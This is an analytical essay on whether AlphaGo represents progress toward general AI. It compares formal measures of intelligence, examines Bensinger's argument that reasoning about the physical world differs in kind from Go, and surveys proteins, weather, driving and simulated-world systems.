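Go is a far more complex environment than any of these four. If the shortest program for Go and an opponent took 1,000 bits, its weight would be a decimal point followed by 301 zeros before the first other digit. Playing like AlphaGo rather than like a beginner would therefore add almost nothing to a system's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly call Deep Blue's universal intelligence very low. They rank it below a trivial learning program that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, then takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. That program can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of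 environments, while Deep Blue can exploit none outside chess. Once its training has ended, AlphaGo is similarly limited to Go.

The claim that AlphaGo has a low score is true on this measure, but it gives little support to the view that AlphaGo is a small version of general intelligence. A program that a student could write in an afternoon scores higher, and nobody considers that program a small version of AGI.

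Υ also may not measure the right thing. If the specialist had been perfect in environment 1 instead of environment 4, it would have scored 0.125, more than twice the generalist's total, despite being able to do only one thing. Υ rewards breadth only indirectly, because an agent can't collect much of the available weight without handling many simple environments. "Simple" here means describable by a short program, and most of what people spend their lives learning would take a very long one. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing what human senses deliver, but they leave the question open for lack of experiments. If people did score low, an AGI that matched them might too. The distinction between "general" and "universal" applies here again, and Υ is closer to a measure of the universal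 kind.

Another difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which the paper calls the *reference machine*. If a language has a two-bit instruction for environment 4 and needs one extra bit for each of the others, the complexities become 4, 6, 6 and 2, the specialist scores 0.25, and the generalist scores 0.103. This reverses their ranking, although neither behaves any differently. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can shift in this way. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and expect the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had found no elegant solution. A language with Go built into it would be a perverse choice, but ruling it out requires a judgement from outside the formula.

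*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper about making decisions with missing data, makes a more basic objection. It accepts tying intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The objection has some force. Preferring simple hypotheses may be good advice for someone who doesn't know their environment, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is most of what intelligence is.

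Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition rather than a test, though they sketched a way to estimate the score by trying agents on randomly generated environment programs. Legg and Veness worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). An exact value isn't needed to conclude that AlphaGo scores low, because AlphaGo is confined to Go.

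### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that a measure should look at how a system came by its skills. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, points out that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like in a given task. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, which he calls *priors*, or they can supply unlimited training data, which he calls *experience*. Either way, the resulting skill says little about how the system would cope with something new. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account:

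- its priors;
- its experience;
- the scope, or range, of the tasks;
- how hard it is to generalise to them from what the system already has.

Three programs could reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game in different ways. One might have the winning strategy programmed in, another might need five million practice games, and a third might need fifty. All three would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the third would be by far the most intelligent and the first would have shown no intelligence.

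AlphaGo Zero took 4.9 million games against itself to overtake the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Someone who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000, about 3% as many. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, since a human professional also studies other people's games and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and Chollet's measure is meant to count such advantages against the learner. But the gap is large, and the program's millions of games made it skilled only at Go.

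Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a human, but not in a machine that may have acquired the skill another way. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which could also be used for many other things. He therefore thinks critics have had good reason to stop counting a task as thinking once a computer can do it, although people sometimes complain that this moves the goalposts. General ability can produce specific skills, but Chollet sees no clear path from a specific skill to general ability. In his view, a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire a broad range of skills. He built a set of puzzles, ARC, on this principle, and a later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts systems into games they have not seen before.

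Chollet argues that people confuse the intelligence of the researchers, who worked out how to make a machine play chess, with that of the machine. This seems right for Deep Blue. AlphaGo Zero is a harder case because its skill at Go came from a training loop rather than from researchers working out how to play. By Chollet's own definition, that loop has some intelligence, even if it learns inefficiently and its scope is narrow. The trained network has none if it no longer learns, however well it plays.

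"No clear path" is also a weaker claim than "no path". Chollet's argument shows that one can't infer general ability from skill at Go. It leaves open whether a method that acquired this skill would, after enough changes, acquire others. That question concerns the stepping-stone claim, and answering it requires evidence about methods.

Efficiency also may not be what forecasters should care about. A future system might learn any job a person can do but need a thousand times as much practice, which it could get cheaply in simulation. It would meet this report's definition of AGI but score rather poorly on efficiency. Like Υ, a scale based on efficiency wouldn't necessarily put AGI at the top.

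### Performance and generality as separate axes

Υ and Chollet's measure each put a system on one line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, use a grid, usually known as "Levels of AGI". Its rows stand for performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Its columns stand for generality, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. Here is a selection of their examples, which reflect the systems of September 2023:

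| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
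| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None yet |

AlphaGo ranks three levels above the ChatGPT of 2023, but AlphaGo is in the narrow column and ChatGPT is in the general one. The grid doesn't show which was nearer to AGI, because it has no way to weigh depth against breadth. A Go program that improves can reach a higher level in the narrow column, but the highest level there contains AlphaZero and AlphaFold, not AGI. To get into the general column, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

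Morris and colleagues deliberately classify systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so Deep Blue and AlphaGo share a cell although they work very differently. They chose this approach partly because there are no agreed methods for checking whether a machine thinks or understands. The grid is useful to a regulator who wants to know what a system can do, but it can't help judge the same-algorithm and shared-parts claims, which are entirely about how systems work.

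Researchers have not settled which tasks a system must master to enter the general column, or how many. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Several later papers try to specify the tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the test-based definition with ten cognitive domains, scores GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. The models were strong on knowledge but severely weak at storing long-term memories. AlphaGo could not take the tests, so its score would be zero or close to it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that earlier efforts, taken together, still miss much of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance, and it proposes a more complete list of abilities.

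*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides the generality axis more finely, into five grades of breadth. These grades classify systems, but they don't show that a general system can be built by extending a narrow one. Similarly, a row of categories between a bicycle and an aeroplane wouldn't help an engineer decide whether to start from a bicycle when building an aeroplane.

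### A continuum that extends beyond AGI

DeepMind's researchers returned to Υ in 2026 for a different purpose, which was to think about what might follow AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, whose co-authors include both Legg and Hutter, describe a continuum of intelligence with three landmarks:

- AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
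- Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.
- Universal AI has the highest possible Υ and marks the end of the continuum.

Treating general intelligence as a continuum lets them avoid setting a precise threshold for AGI or ASI. They need only a large gap between the two. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, also begins with this idea, in a section titled "The continuum of general intelligence".

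The longer paper gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that is not ASI, because it is superhuman in only one domain. But every agent has some value of Υ, so AlphaGo is still on the continuum, somewhere near the bottom. Genewein and colleagues add that they don't use the score literally, and that one could restrict the tasks to those of present and future human interest. This restriction would remove the worry that people might score low, but it would also bring back the human-centred choice of tasks that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. If the restriction were strict, many of Universal AI's proofs of optimality would no longer hold.

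Universal AI has an exact definition, an imaginary agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives simpler ones more weight, looks ahead through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. AlphaGo's planning resembles AIXI's, since it also looks ahead and compares the results. But AIXI has to work out which environment it is in, whereas AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go. AIXI is also weak evidence about real machines, because an AGI that people manage to build may not resemble it at all.

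Genewein and colleagues also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's design and training procedure together. The same distinction matters for the claim that AlphaGo is a small AGI. The trained program can only play Go, but AlphaZero's training procedure worked for three games, so the procedure belongs higher on the continuum than any program it produced. People who favour the small-versions view are probably thinking of the procedure, while sceptics who bring up noughts and crosses are thinking of the trained program.

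The definition does not imply that gradual improvement can move a system along the continuum of scores, and the paper allows for the possibility that it can't. One of its four possible routes from AGI to ASI is a change of paradigm, in which researchers replace today's methods with different ones. According to the paper, the abilities of real systems will also probably be jagged, with superhuman results on some tasks before they reach human level on others, even though the ideal score rises smoothly with computation. So if Mitchell means that narrow AI does not lead to general AI when she denies that they lie on a continuum, the existence of Υ does not refute her.

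### Which claims are matters of definition

The low-score claim depends on the choice of measure. On Υ, AlphaGo scores very low. On Chollet's measure, the trained program scores zero and its training procedure scores a little. On the Levels of AGI grid, AlphaGo rates high for performance, but in a column that doesn't lead to AGI. Anyone could reach these results knowing only that AlphaGo plays nothing but Go and how much practice it had. The results didn't change much when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so a forecaster who accepts the low-score claim has learned almost nothing about when AGI will arrive.

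The remaining claims are factual, and they need different evidence. To test the same-algorithm claim, researchers would have to run AlphaGo's algorithm in larger domains and see whether more computation keeps widening what it can do. This would be difficult because the algorithm needs exact rules to search with and a clear result to learn from, and most domains have neither. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of exact rules, but it still needs a clear result to learn from.

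The shared-parts claim is easier to support but harder to prove. If developers of more general systems adopt tree search or learning from self-play and get better results, those parts are useful. It would be very hard to show that they are necessary, meaning that nobody could build AGI without them. For most forecasts, it is enough that a part is useful, provided the lack of it was holding AGI back.

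In the stepping-stone claim, "improving" a Go program could mean making it stronger or making it broader. AlphaGo Zero became stronger without becoming broader. AlphaZero and MuZero became broader when their designers removed assumptions that had suited Go, so the claim should be judged by whether they or anyone else could keep removing such assumptions outside games.

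## The argument that reasoning about the physical world is a different kind of work

AlphaZero and MuZero became broader as their designers removed assumptions that had suited only Go. Rob Bensinger doubts that such removals could lead all the way to a system that reasons about the physical world, because he thinks the world poses problems that Go does not. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He put the argument forward in online discussions in 2021 and developed it in an essay in 2023. It has four premises:

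1. AlphaGo's *hypothesis space*, the set of possible situations and developments that it can represent and compare, contains only Go positions and sequences of them.
2. A computer can simulate a game of Go in full detail, but nothing can simulate the physical world in full detail.
3. Anyone reasoning about the world therefore has to choose how detailed a picture to use and which parts of the world to think about, and has to spend nearly all their effort on the few questions that matter.
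4. Problems in the world vary so much that the rules of thumb for making these choices must themselves be general, whereas AlphaGo's can be specific to Go.

He concludes that reasoning efficiently about the world means solving at least some problems that differ in kind from the ones AlphaGo solves. In 2021 he said more bluntly that he did not believe we already had "baby AGIs".

The words "at least some" make the conclusion milder than it sounds. Bensinger accepted that AI's successes up to 2021 were real evidence that researchers had found key parts of physical reasoning, or forerunners of them. He even suggested picturing AGI as AlphaGo with the physical world in place of the board. This comparison seems to describe what AGI would achieve rather than how anyone would build it, though it sounds like the small-versions view. His position falls between the parts view and the different-kind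 view.

### What makes Go easy for a computer

Go is hard for people, but among the problems that AI researchers work on it belongs to the simplest category, according to *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, an essay from 2018. The essay lists the properties that make a task easy to learn and finds all of them in Go:

- *Deterministic:* a move has exactly one result, with no dice.
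- *Discrete:* a player picks from a finite list of moves.
- *Static:* the board stays as it is while a player thinks.
- *Fully observable:* both players see every stone.
- *Fully known:* the rules cover everything that can happen.
- *Episodic:* the game ends, and the next one starts from an empty board.
- *Cheap to simulate:* a computer can play out a game in very little time.
- *Easy to score:* the rules determine who won.

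The essay also calls Go "single-agent", which is an odd description of a two-player game, although in self-play the opponent is a copy of the program. The only real difficulty the essay names is the huge number of possible moves.

A surgeon operating on a heart has almost none of these advantages. The same cut can have different results in different patients. The heart bleeds while the surgeon thinks, and much of what matters is out of sight. Doctors do not know all the rules of how the body works. If the patient dies a month later, the operation may or may not have been the cause, and the surgeon can't start again with the same patient.

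Simulation matters most to programs that learn by practising, as AlphaGo Zero does. Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all the famous results had come from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her simulations captured the basic physics but missed the details of how surfaces touch, so a robot arm had to practise on real bottles to learn to screw on a cap. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a robot needed as many attempts at the bottle cap, and each took ten seconds, the practice would take about nineteen months. At four hours each, 4.9 million heart operations would take more than 2,200 years.

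Scoring is also harder outside games. In chess, AlphaZero's designers could define the whole goal by scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A self-driving car should deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life when it is uncertain what will happen, and there is no agreed formula for scoring that. Using a poor substitute for the real goal can do harm. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter with the aim of engaging people. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that racist insults turned out to be the best way to do this. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

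In a December 2018 interview with VentureBeat, Hassabis similarly said that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the transitions between states are well specified and easy to learn. He called the real world "much more tricky to figure out", and thought a system would have to figure it out in order to plan. This agrees with much of Bensinger's second premise, but "more tricky" describes a difference of degree rather than kind.

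### How errors add up in a plan

Transitions matter so much because a planner has to predict what one action will lead to, then what the next action will lead to from there, and so on. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 steps of a plan go as predicted is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If each has a 95% chance, it is only about 8%. The table also includes a shorter plan and one about as long as a game of Go.

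| Each step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the rules of Go) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 22% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.05% |

The row for Go covers only how moves change the board. AlphaGo cannot predict with certainty which moves its opponent will choose, so it searches through the likely replies. But it can compute exactly where the stones will be after any sequence of moves it considers.

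A system that has to learn its model is in one of the lower rows, and it may lack the information to determine which. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that a learned model is only an estimate and is very different from a perfect one, especially when reality is complex. MuZero's results fit this, since longer searches helped it much less in Atari games than in Go.

In practice, errors may not accumulate as quickly as they do in the table, because people seldom carry out 50 steps without checking the results along the way. A driver watches the road and corrects the steering, just as AlphaGo starts a new search after each move. The outcome then depends on whether the planner can notice and undo a mistake before it does harm, which drivers usually can and surgeons sometimes can't. But real errors are not independent. If a plan wrongly assumes at the third step that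 a bridge is open, the remaining 47 steps can't be carried out as planned.

A planner can also use fewer and larger steps. Someone flying from London to Tokyo would do better to plan five stages (reach the airport, check in, board, land, and take a train into the city) than to try to predict every footstep. If each stage has a 99% chance of going right, the whole plan has about a 95% chance. The plan is reliable because most of the things she cannot predict don't matter at that level of detail. This is a good reason to take Bensinger's third premise seriously, since a reasoner that chose the wrong level of detail would find its predictions failing after a few steps, however much computing power it had.

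### A difference of kind or of size

A difference is one of size if more computation, more practice or a larger network would remove it without a change in design, and one of kind if designers would have to add something new. This is only a rough test, but it makes the premises easier to examine.

The premise about AlphaGo's hypothesis space is easy to confirm. A Go board has 361 points, and each can be empty, black or white. That gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, including illegal ones. None of them represents a physical situation such as a tired opponent or tea spilled on the board. A larger board, whatever its size, would only add more arrangements of stones.

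But this describes AlphaGo after its designers had fixed its inputs. MuZero's hidden state can represent anything that helps predict rewards and good moves, and it learns to represent features of Go only when MuZero trains on Go. The method isn't limited to board games, though it needs a reward and an environment to practise in. So the premise is much stronger as an objection to the trained Go program than to the line of research that produced it.

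The premise about simulation also needs some care, because brute calculation fails in Go too. A computer can work out any single step in Go exactly, but there are too many steps to work out them all. In the physical world, it cannot work out even one step exactly. A glass of water contains more than 10²⁴ molecules, and no computer could record where they all are, while an entire Go position fits into 72 bytes. More computing power helps with Go but would never help enough with the water, so a system has to use an approximate model, which AlphaGo does not have. MuZero does have one, though only for games.

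Researchers have already encountered some of these differences within games. Before AlphaZero, an article in Communications of the ACM expressed doubt that AlphaGo's algorithm would extend even to other board games, because evaluating positions by random playouts had long been known to work unusually well in Go. AlphaZero later mastered chess and shogi without playouts.

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* gave Dota 2 as an example of a game "far beyond our grasp right now". Dota 2 is an online video game in which teams fight in real time, and it lacks several of the properties on the list. In the summer of the same year, VentureBeat reported that the AI system OpenAI Five had beaten a team that included four professional players. The system had practised the equivalent of 180 years of play every day, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. The obstacle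 seems to have been largely a matter of scale.

Hidden cards and chance, by contrast, change what a search has to do. Each chess move leads to one position, so a search tree needs branches only for the players' choices. Ozair, Li and colleagues observe in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* that planning with a model had succeeded only in environments that were deterministic and fully observed. They add a network that learns a small set of codes for the different effects an action may have. The tree search then branches over these codes as well as over the agent's own actions, which more training alone would not have made AlphaZero do. A car planner of this type, for example, might have one branch in which a pedestrian waits at the kerb and another in which he steps out.

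By the rough test, this is a difference in kind. But a team of researchers proposed a way around it in one paper, which suggests that an ability that is different in kind need not be far away. Bensinger's argument is good reason to think that AlphaGo lacks some necessary parts. It doesn't establish how many are missing or how hard they are to find, and the date of AGI depends on both.

### Choosing what to think about

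Bensinger thinks that reasoning about the world takes enormous focus, with most of the computation going into a tiny share of the possible questions. AlphaGo also concentrates its computation on a tiny share of the possibilities. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so there are nearly four billion sequences of four moves. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move, so it can examine at most one in two million of them. The network's move probabilities and position estimates, together with the selection rule, determine which ones.

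Like a general reasoner, AlphaGo chooses what to search, but it can choose only from the moves the rules allow, each of which is one stone on one point. A human player may think, "If I make this group safe, I can attack on the right", and treat a dozen moves as a single step. AlphaGo's search has no such step. Its networks may well contain something like the idea of a safe group, as AlphaZero's contain something like king safety, but the search cannot switch to planning in groups for a while and then return to single stones.

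A doctor is not given a list of options the way AlphaGo is given its legal moves. When a patient keeps fainting, the doctor might consider the electrical signals in his heart, a drug he started taking last month or the ladder he climbs at work. Each calls for a different description of the same man. She has to decide which to pursue, and thinking harder about his cells will not help if he is fainting because he skips breakfast.

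Designers could try to build such changes of level into a learning system. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described one approach to VentureBeat in 2018. He worried that rewards carry too little information to train a large system, which he compared to a company whose chief executive learns once a quarter whether it made a profit. If the chief executive sets goals for the vice presidents, and they set goals for their own staff, everyone gets rewards to learn from more often. A planner organised this way would work with large steps at the top and small ones below. That would supply some of what AlphaGo's search lacks, though the system would still have to learn which subgoals were worth setting.

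*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* similarly argues that an agent needs a general ability in a world with so many levels, each with its own rules. A ball follows different rules from the particles it consists of, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with those of grammar, yet people master all of these. This argument is plausible. The essay also claims that human thinking is universally capable, because anything can be described mathematically and pen and paper can make up for a limited memory. This does not follow, because a description may exist that no person would ever find, or could follow in a lifetime. Bensinger's argument does not require human thinking to be universally capable, and he grants that human brains are not perfectly general.

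His weakest premise is that the rules of thumb for choosing what to think about must be general. Human experts' rules of thumb mostly aren't. A chess master's sense of which moves deserve attention does not help him find a fault in a contract. People do have a general ability to learn such rules in one field after another, along with some sense of which field they are in. The premise is more convincing if it requires only that this ability to learn be general. AlphaZero's training loop meets this requirement to a small degree, since the same loop produced separate rules of thumb for three games.

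Bensinger allows that a general system's programmers might solve some of the hard problems, that the training process might solve others, and that the system might solve some itself as it refines its thinking. People decided that AlphaGo should represent the stones and not the temperature of the room, but language models can now do part of that job. Researchers have had them write a program that simulates an unfamiliar game, including games with hidden cards, and then pass the program to a search algorithm. The language model chooses what the simulation keeps track of, and the search uses the simulation to plan, as AlphaGo's search does. This is far easier than deciding how to model a fainting patient, because games come with written rules. Still, it shows that a search like AlphaGo's can be one component of a system in which another component chooses what to represent.

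### Do existing systems reason about the world "at all"?

Bensinger expected a leap in ability at the point where AI could first reason about messy physical environments "at all". Another participant in the 2021 discussion asked whether AI had already passed that point, since some systems could arguably reason about the physical world, though poorly. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could continue a passage about physical surroundings. MuZero learned a model of its environment, and Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steered cars on real roads.

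Bensinger replied that MuZero and Autopilot did not count in his sense. He could see a case for counting GPT-3, but he didn't think it qualified. He did not offer a test for deciding which systems do.

His verdict on MuZero is easy to accept, because board games and Atari screens are not messy physical environments. Autopilot is harder to dismiss, because roads have weather, hidden pedestrians and drivers who break the rules, and a mistake there can kill someone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that a self-driving car does not need general intelligence, but anything with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive. On Brooks's account, a car that copes with traffic has done part of what AGI must do, and done it in the physical world. It has not shown that it could do anything else, so it fails a test of *general* physical reasoning. But it fails only because of the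 word "general", so the words "at all" add nothing.

The first premise no longer helps Bensinger's case when the system is GPT-3. A language model's hypothesis space, so far as it has one, covers nearly everything that people write about, including hearts, bridges and spilled tea. Bensinger's case against AlphaGo was that it can represent only Go positions, so the claim that a language model represents only words, and not the things they refer to, would need a separate argument.

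The problem is partly the standard he set. Earlier in the discussion he had described general intelligence as carrying out long chains of reasoning that bring messy physical surroundings into specific, complicated states, as people do in science and engineering. A child who dams a stream with stones and mud hardly meets that standard, but she is still reasoning about the physical world. If only reasoning like an engineer's counts, every weaker system scores zero by definition, and the jump from nothing to something when AI meets the standard is partly a result of where he set it.

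Bensinger could answer that he means a mechanism that the child and the engineer share and GPT-3 lacks. He did say that he doesn't think human brains are just larger chimpanzee brains, though he wasn't sure the disagreement depended on this. Such a mechanism would make his threshold real. But to show that it exists, someone would have to say what it is, or at least what a system without it could never do.

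Bensinger's premises suggest a test. Researchers could give a system practical problems that call for different levels of description, without telling it which level to use. They might ask why a footbridge sways when a crowd walks across it, why one patient in a ward keeps catching infections, or why buses on a busy route arrive in pairs. The first problem needs some mechanics, the second may involve bacteria or the cleaning rota, and the third involves only passengers and timetables. The researchers would record how often the system picked a useful level, especially in fields far from its training, and whether it could carry the reasoning through and recover from a failed attempt. They would then repeat the test with successive versions of the system. If the scores rose gradually, physical reasoning would come in degrees, and the early versions would have done it poorly but "at all". If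 the scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply in every field together, that would support Bensinger's threshold.

Today's language models often pick a sensible level when asked such questions in words. Many of the best-known questions have answers somewhere in the training text, so a fair test would need new ones. Answering a question is also easier than changing the state of a real ward. Even so, the claim that a system never faces the choice is much harder to make about these models than about AlphaGo.

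### Which of the predictions events can test

By 2023, Bensinger accepted that GPT-4 might already count as AGI under some definitions. He therefore made his predictions about a higher threshold, "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI that can do science, technology, engineering and mathematics at a human level. It is easier to check whether an AI meets this threshold than whether it can reason "at all", because there are standards for good scientific work.

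He named two abilities that he expected people to automate only after they had built such a system, if ever: performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, untidy operating theatre, and matching a smart human scientist across all the work in one hard science. A robot that could do nothing but surgery would refute the first prediction if it succeeded in ordinary hospitals, but not if it succeeded only in a carefully prepared laboratory. He suspected that a narrow system could do either job in principle, and predicted only that people would find out how to build general reasoners first. His argument would therefore survive one narrow robot surgeon, but it would look weaker, because the robot would have handled a messy part of the physical world without general rules of thumb.

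His forecast is too vague to have been proven wrong yet. He thought STEM-level AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away (2028 or 2038), but probably not 50.

In the 2021 discussion, Bensinger expected AI to acquire the sciences more or less together, because he thought they all draw on the same ability to reason about the world. He pointed out that nobody had seen AI produce most of the progress in biochemistry but fail for years to make headway in aerospace engineering. If AI came to dominate a few sciences and stayed weak in others despite serious effort, that would be evidence against a single general ability. The comparison would have to account for differences in data and in how easily results can be checked, since a field with millions of recorded examples may advance first for that reason alone.

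The 2023 essay also quotes Bensinger's MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who wrote in early 2021 that good computer programming and good theorem proving were each a hair's breadth from full AGI. Both abilities are convenient to test, because a computer can run a program and check a formal proof. They are also the parts of science and engineering most like Go, with exact rules and a clear result. If AI became excellent at both and still could not plan a laboratory experiment or manage a building site, Soares would have been wrong, but Bensinger's distinction between Go and the physical world would be more plausible. Language models were already writing and debugging software in January 2026, when Hassabis judged that AGI was still far off. Soares could reply that he had meant better programming than that, and he did say at the time that bad versions would not count.

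## Systems that fall between a board game and the physical world

Bensinger contrasted Go with the physical world, but several AI systems don't fit neatly on either side. Some predict physical things, such as the shapes of proteins or next week's weather, but each does only one job. Others learn to navigate worlds that exist only in a computer. Bounded games and the physical world are therefore not two separate kinds of task. The important questions about each system are what it represents, who chose the level of detail, and what it cannot do as a result.

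### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented its best-known version in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The team included Hassabis and David Silver, who had both worked on AlphaGo.

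A protein chain could fold in far too many ways to try them all, so AlphaFold also takes in the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) presents evidence that the program uses this information to find roughly the right shape, then relies on a learned, approximate energy function that scores how stable a shape is. The related sequences narrow down the possibilities, as AlphaGo's policy network does, and the energy function scores candidates, as its value network does.

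AlphaFold seems to have learned some physics, though perhaps not much. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* concludes that AlphaFold's learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near stable shapes. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that both programs keep predicting the same structure after mutations that should have changed it.

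AlphaFold's designers chose to represent where atoms are but not how they move, and the structures available for training are also mostly static. The enzyme adenylate kinase opens and closes as it works, but AlphaFold accurately predicts only the closed state, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review. A biologist who cared about the movement would switch to a method that follows the protein over time, but AlphaFold cannot switch methods.

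### Weather

Traditional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how air and heat move. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, instead learned from about four decades of past weather. It divides the globe into 720 × 1,440 cells and stores 227 numbers for each, such as the temperature and wind at different heights, according to *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023). That makes about 235 million numbers in all. GraphCast predicts what these numbers will be six hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next one, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

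People chose every part of this description. A cell is about 30 kilometres across at the equator, so the grid can miss a whole thunderstorm. The original GraphCast has 37 levels of height, while the version in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) has 13. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A week's forecast takes 168 one-hour steps but only seven 24-hour steps, and fewer steps give errors less chance to build up. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain or snow.

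These models seem to have learned some physics within their grids. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) gave Pangu-Weather four artificial situations with well-known outcomes, including steady heating in the tropics and the growth of a hurricane. The model responded in realistic ways, though the responses were not always the right size. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) ran a harder test, correcting one quantity, such as wind, partway through a 60-day forecast. Wind, temperature and pressure depend on each other in the real atmosphere, so a model that has learned the connections should then correct its other predictions. Two of the four models did this sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this kind of correction mostly fails. The results for the other two were less convincing.

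Record-breaking weather tests whether a model can go beyond its training data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. Over all forecasts, the learned models mostly did better, but for record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model did better at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models underestimated the records, and did worse the further an event exceeded the old record.

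*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that learned models that output a range of possible forecasts, instead of a single one, do better than numerical models on record heat. The weakness of other learned models in new conditions may therefore come partly from training them to give one best guess, which tends to pull forecasts towards the average.

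### Roads

A driverless taxi has to act in the physical world as well as predict it. By the end of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars track lanes, signals and road users, predict where the road users will go, and compare what they sense with detailed maps the company makes in advance. Engineers chose these categories and the areas where the cars may drive.

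These limits make driving somewhat more like a bounded game. A service area has a boundary, as a Go board does, but the traffic inside it is still unpredictable. The driving system also lacks a wider understanding of its job. If a passenger slumps over in the back seat, he may need a hospital more than a ride to his office. A human taxi driver would see this at once, but a driving system needs engineers to have planned for it or someone at the company to step in.

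### Worlds inside a computer

DreamerV3, like MuZero, learns a world model that works on hidden states. It learns to choose actions by training on sequences that the model generates, which greatly reduces the amount of real play it needs, and it doesn't run a tree search before each move as MuZero does. Its hidden state must also contain enough information to reconstruct the screen image, which MuZero doesn't require.

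*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human play or following a specially designed series of easier tasks. Minecraft generates a new world for every game, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. The researchers trained DreamerV3 agents on the game without adjusting any settings for it, and every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2025, a single configuration handled more than 150 tasks, though each task still needed its own training, as with AlphaZero.

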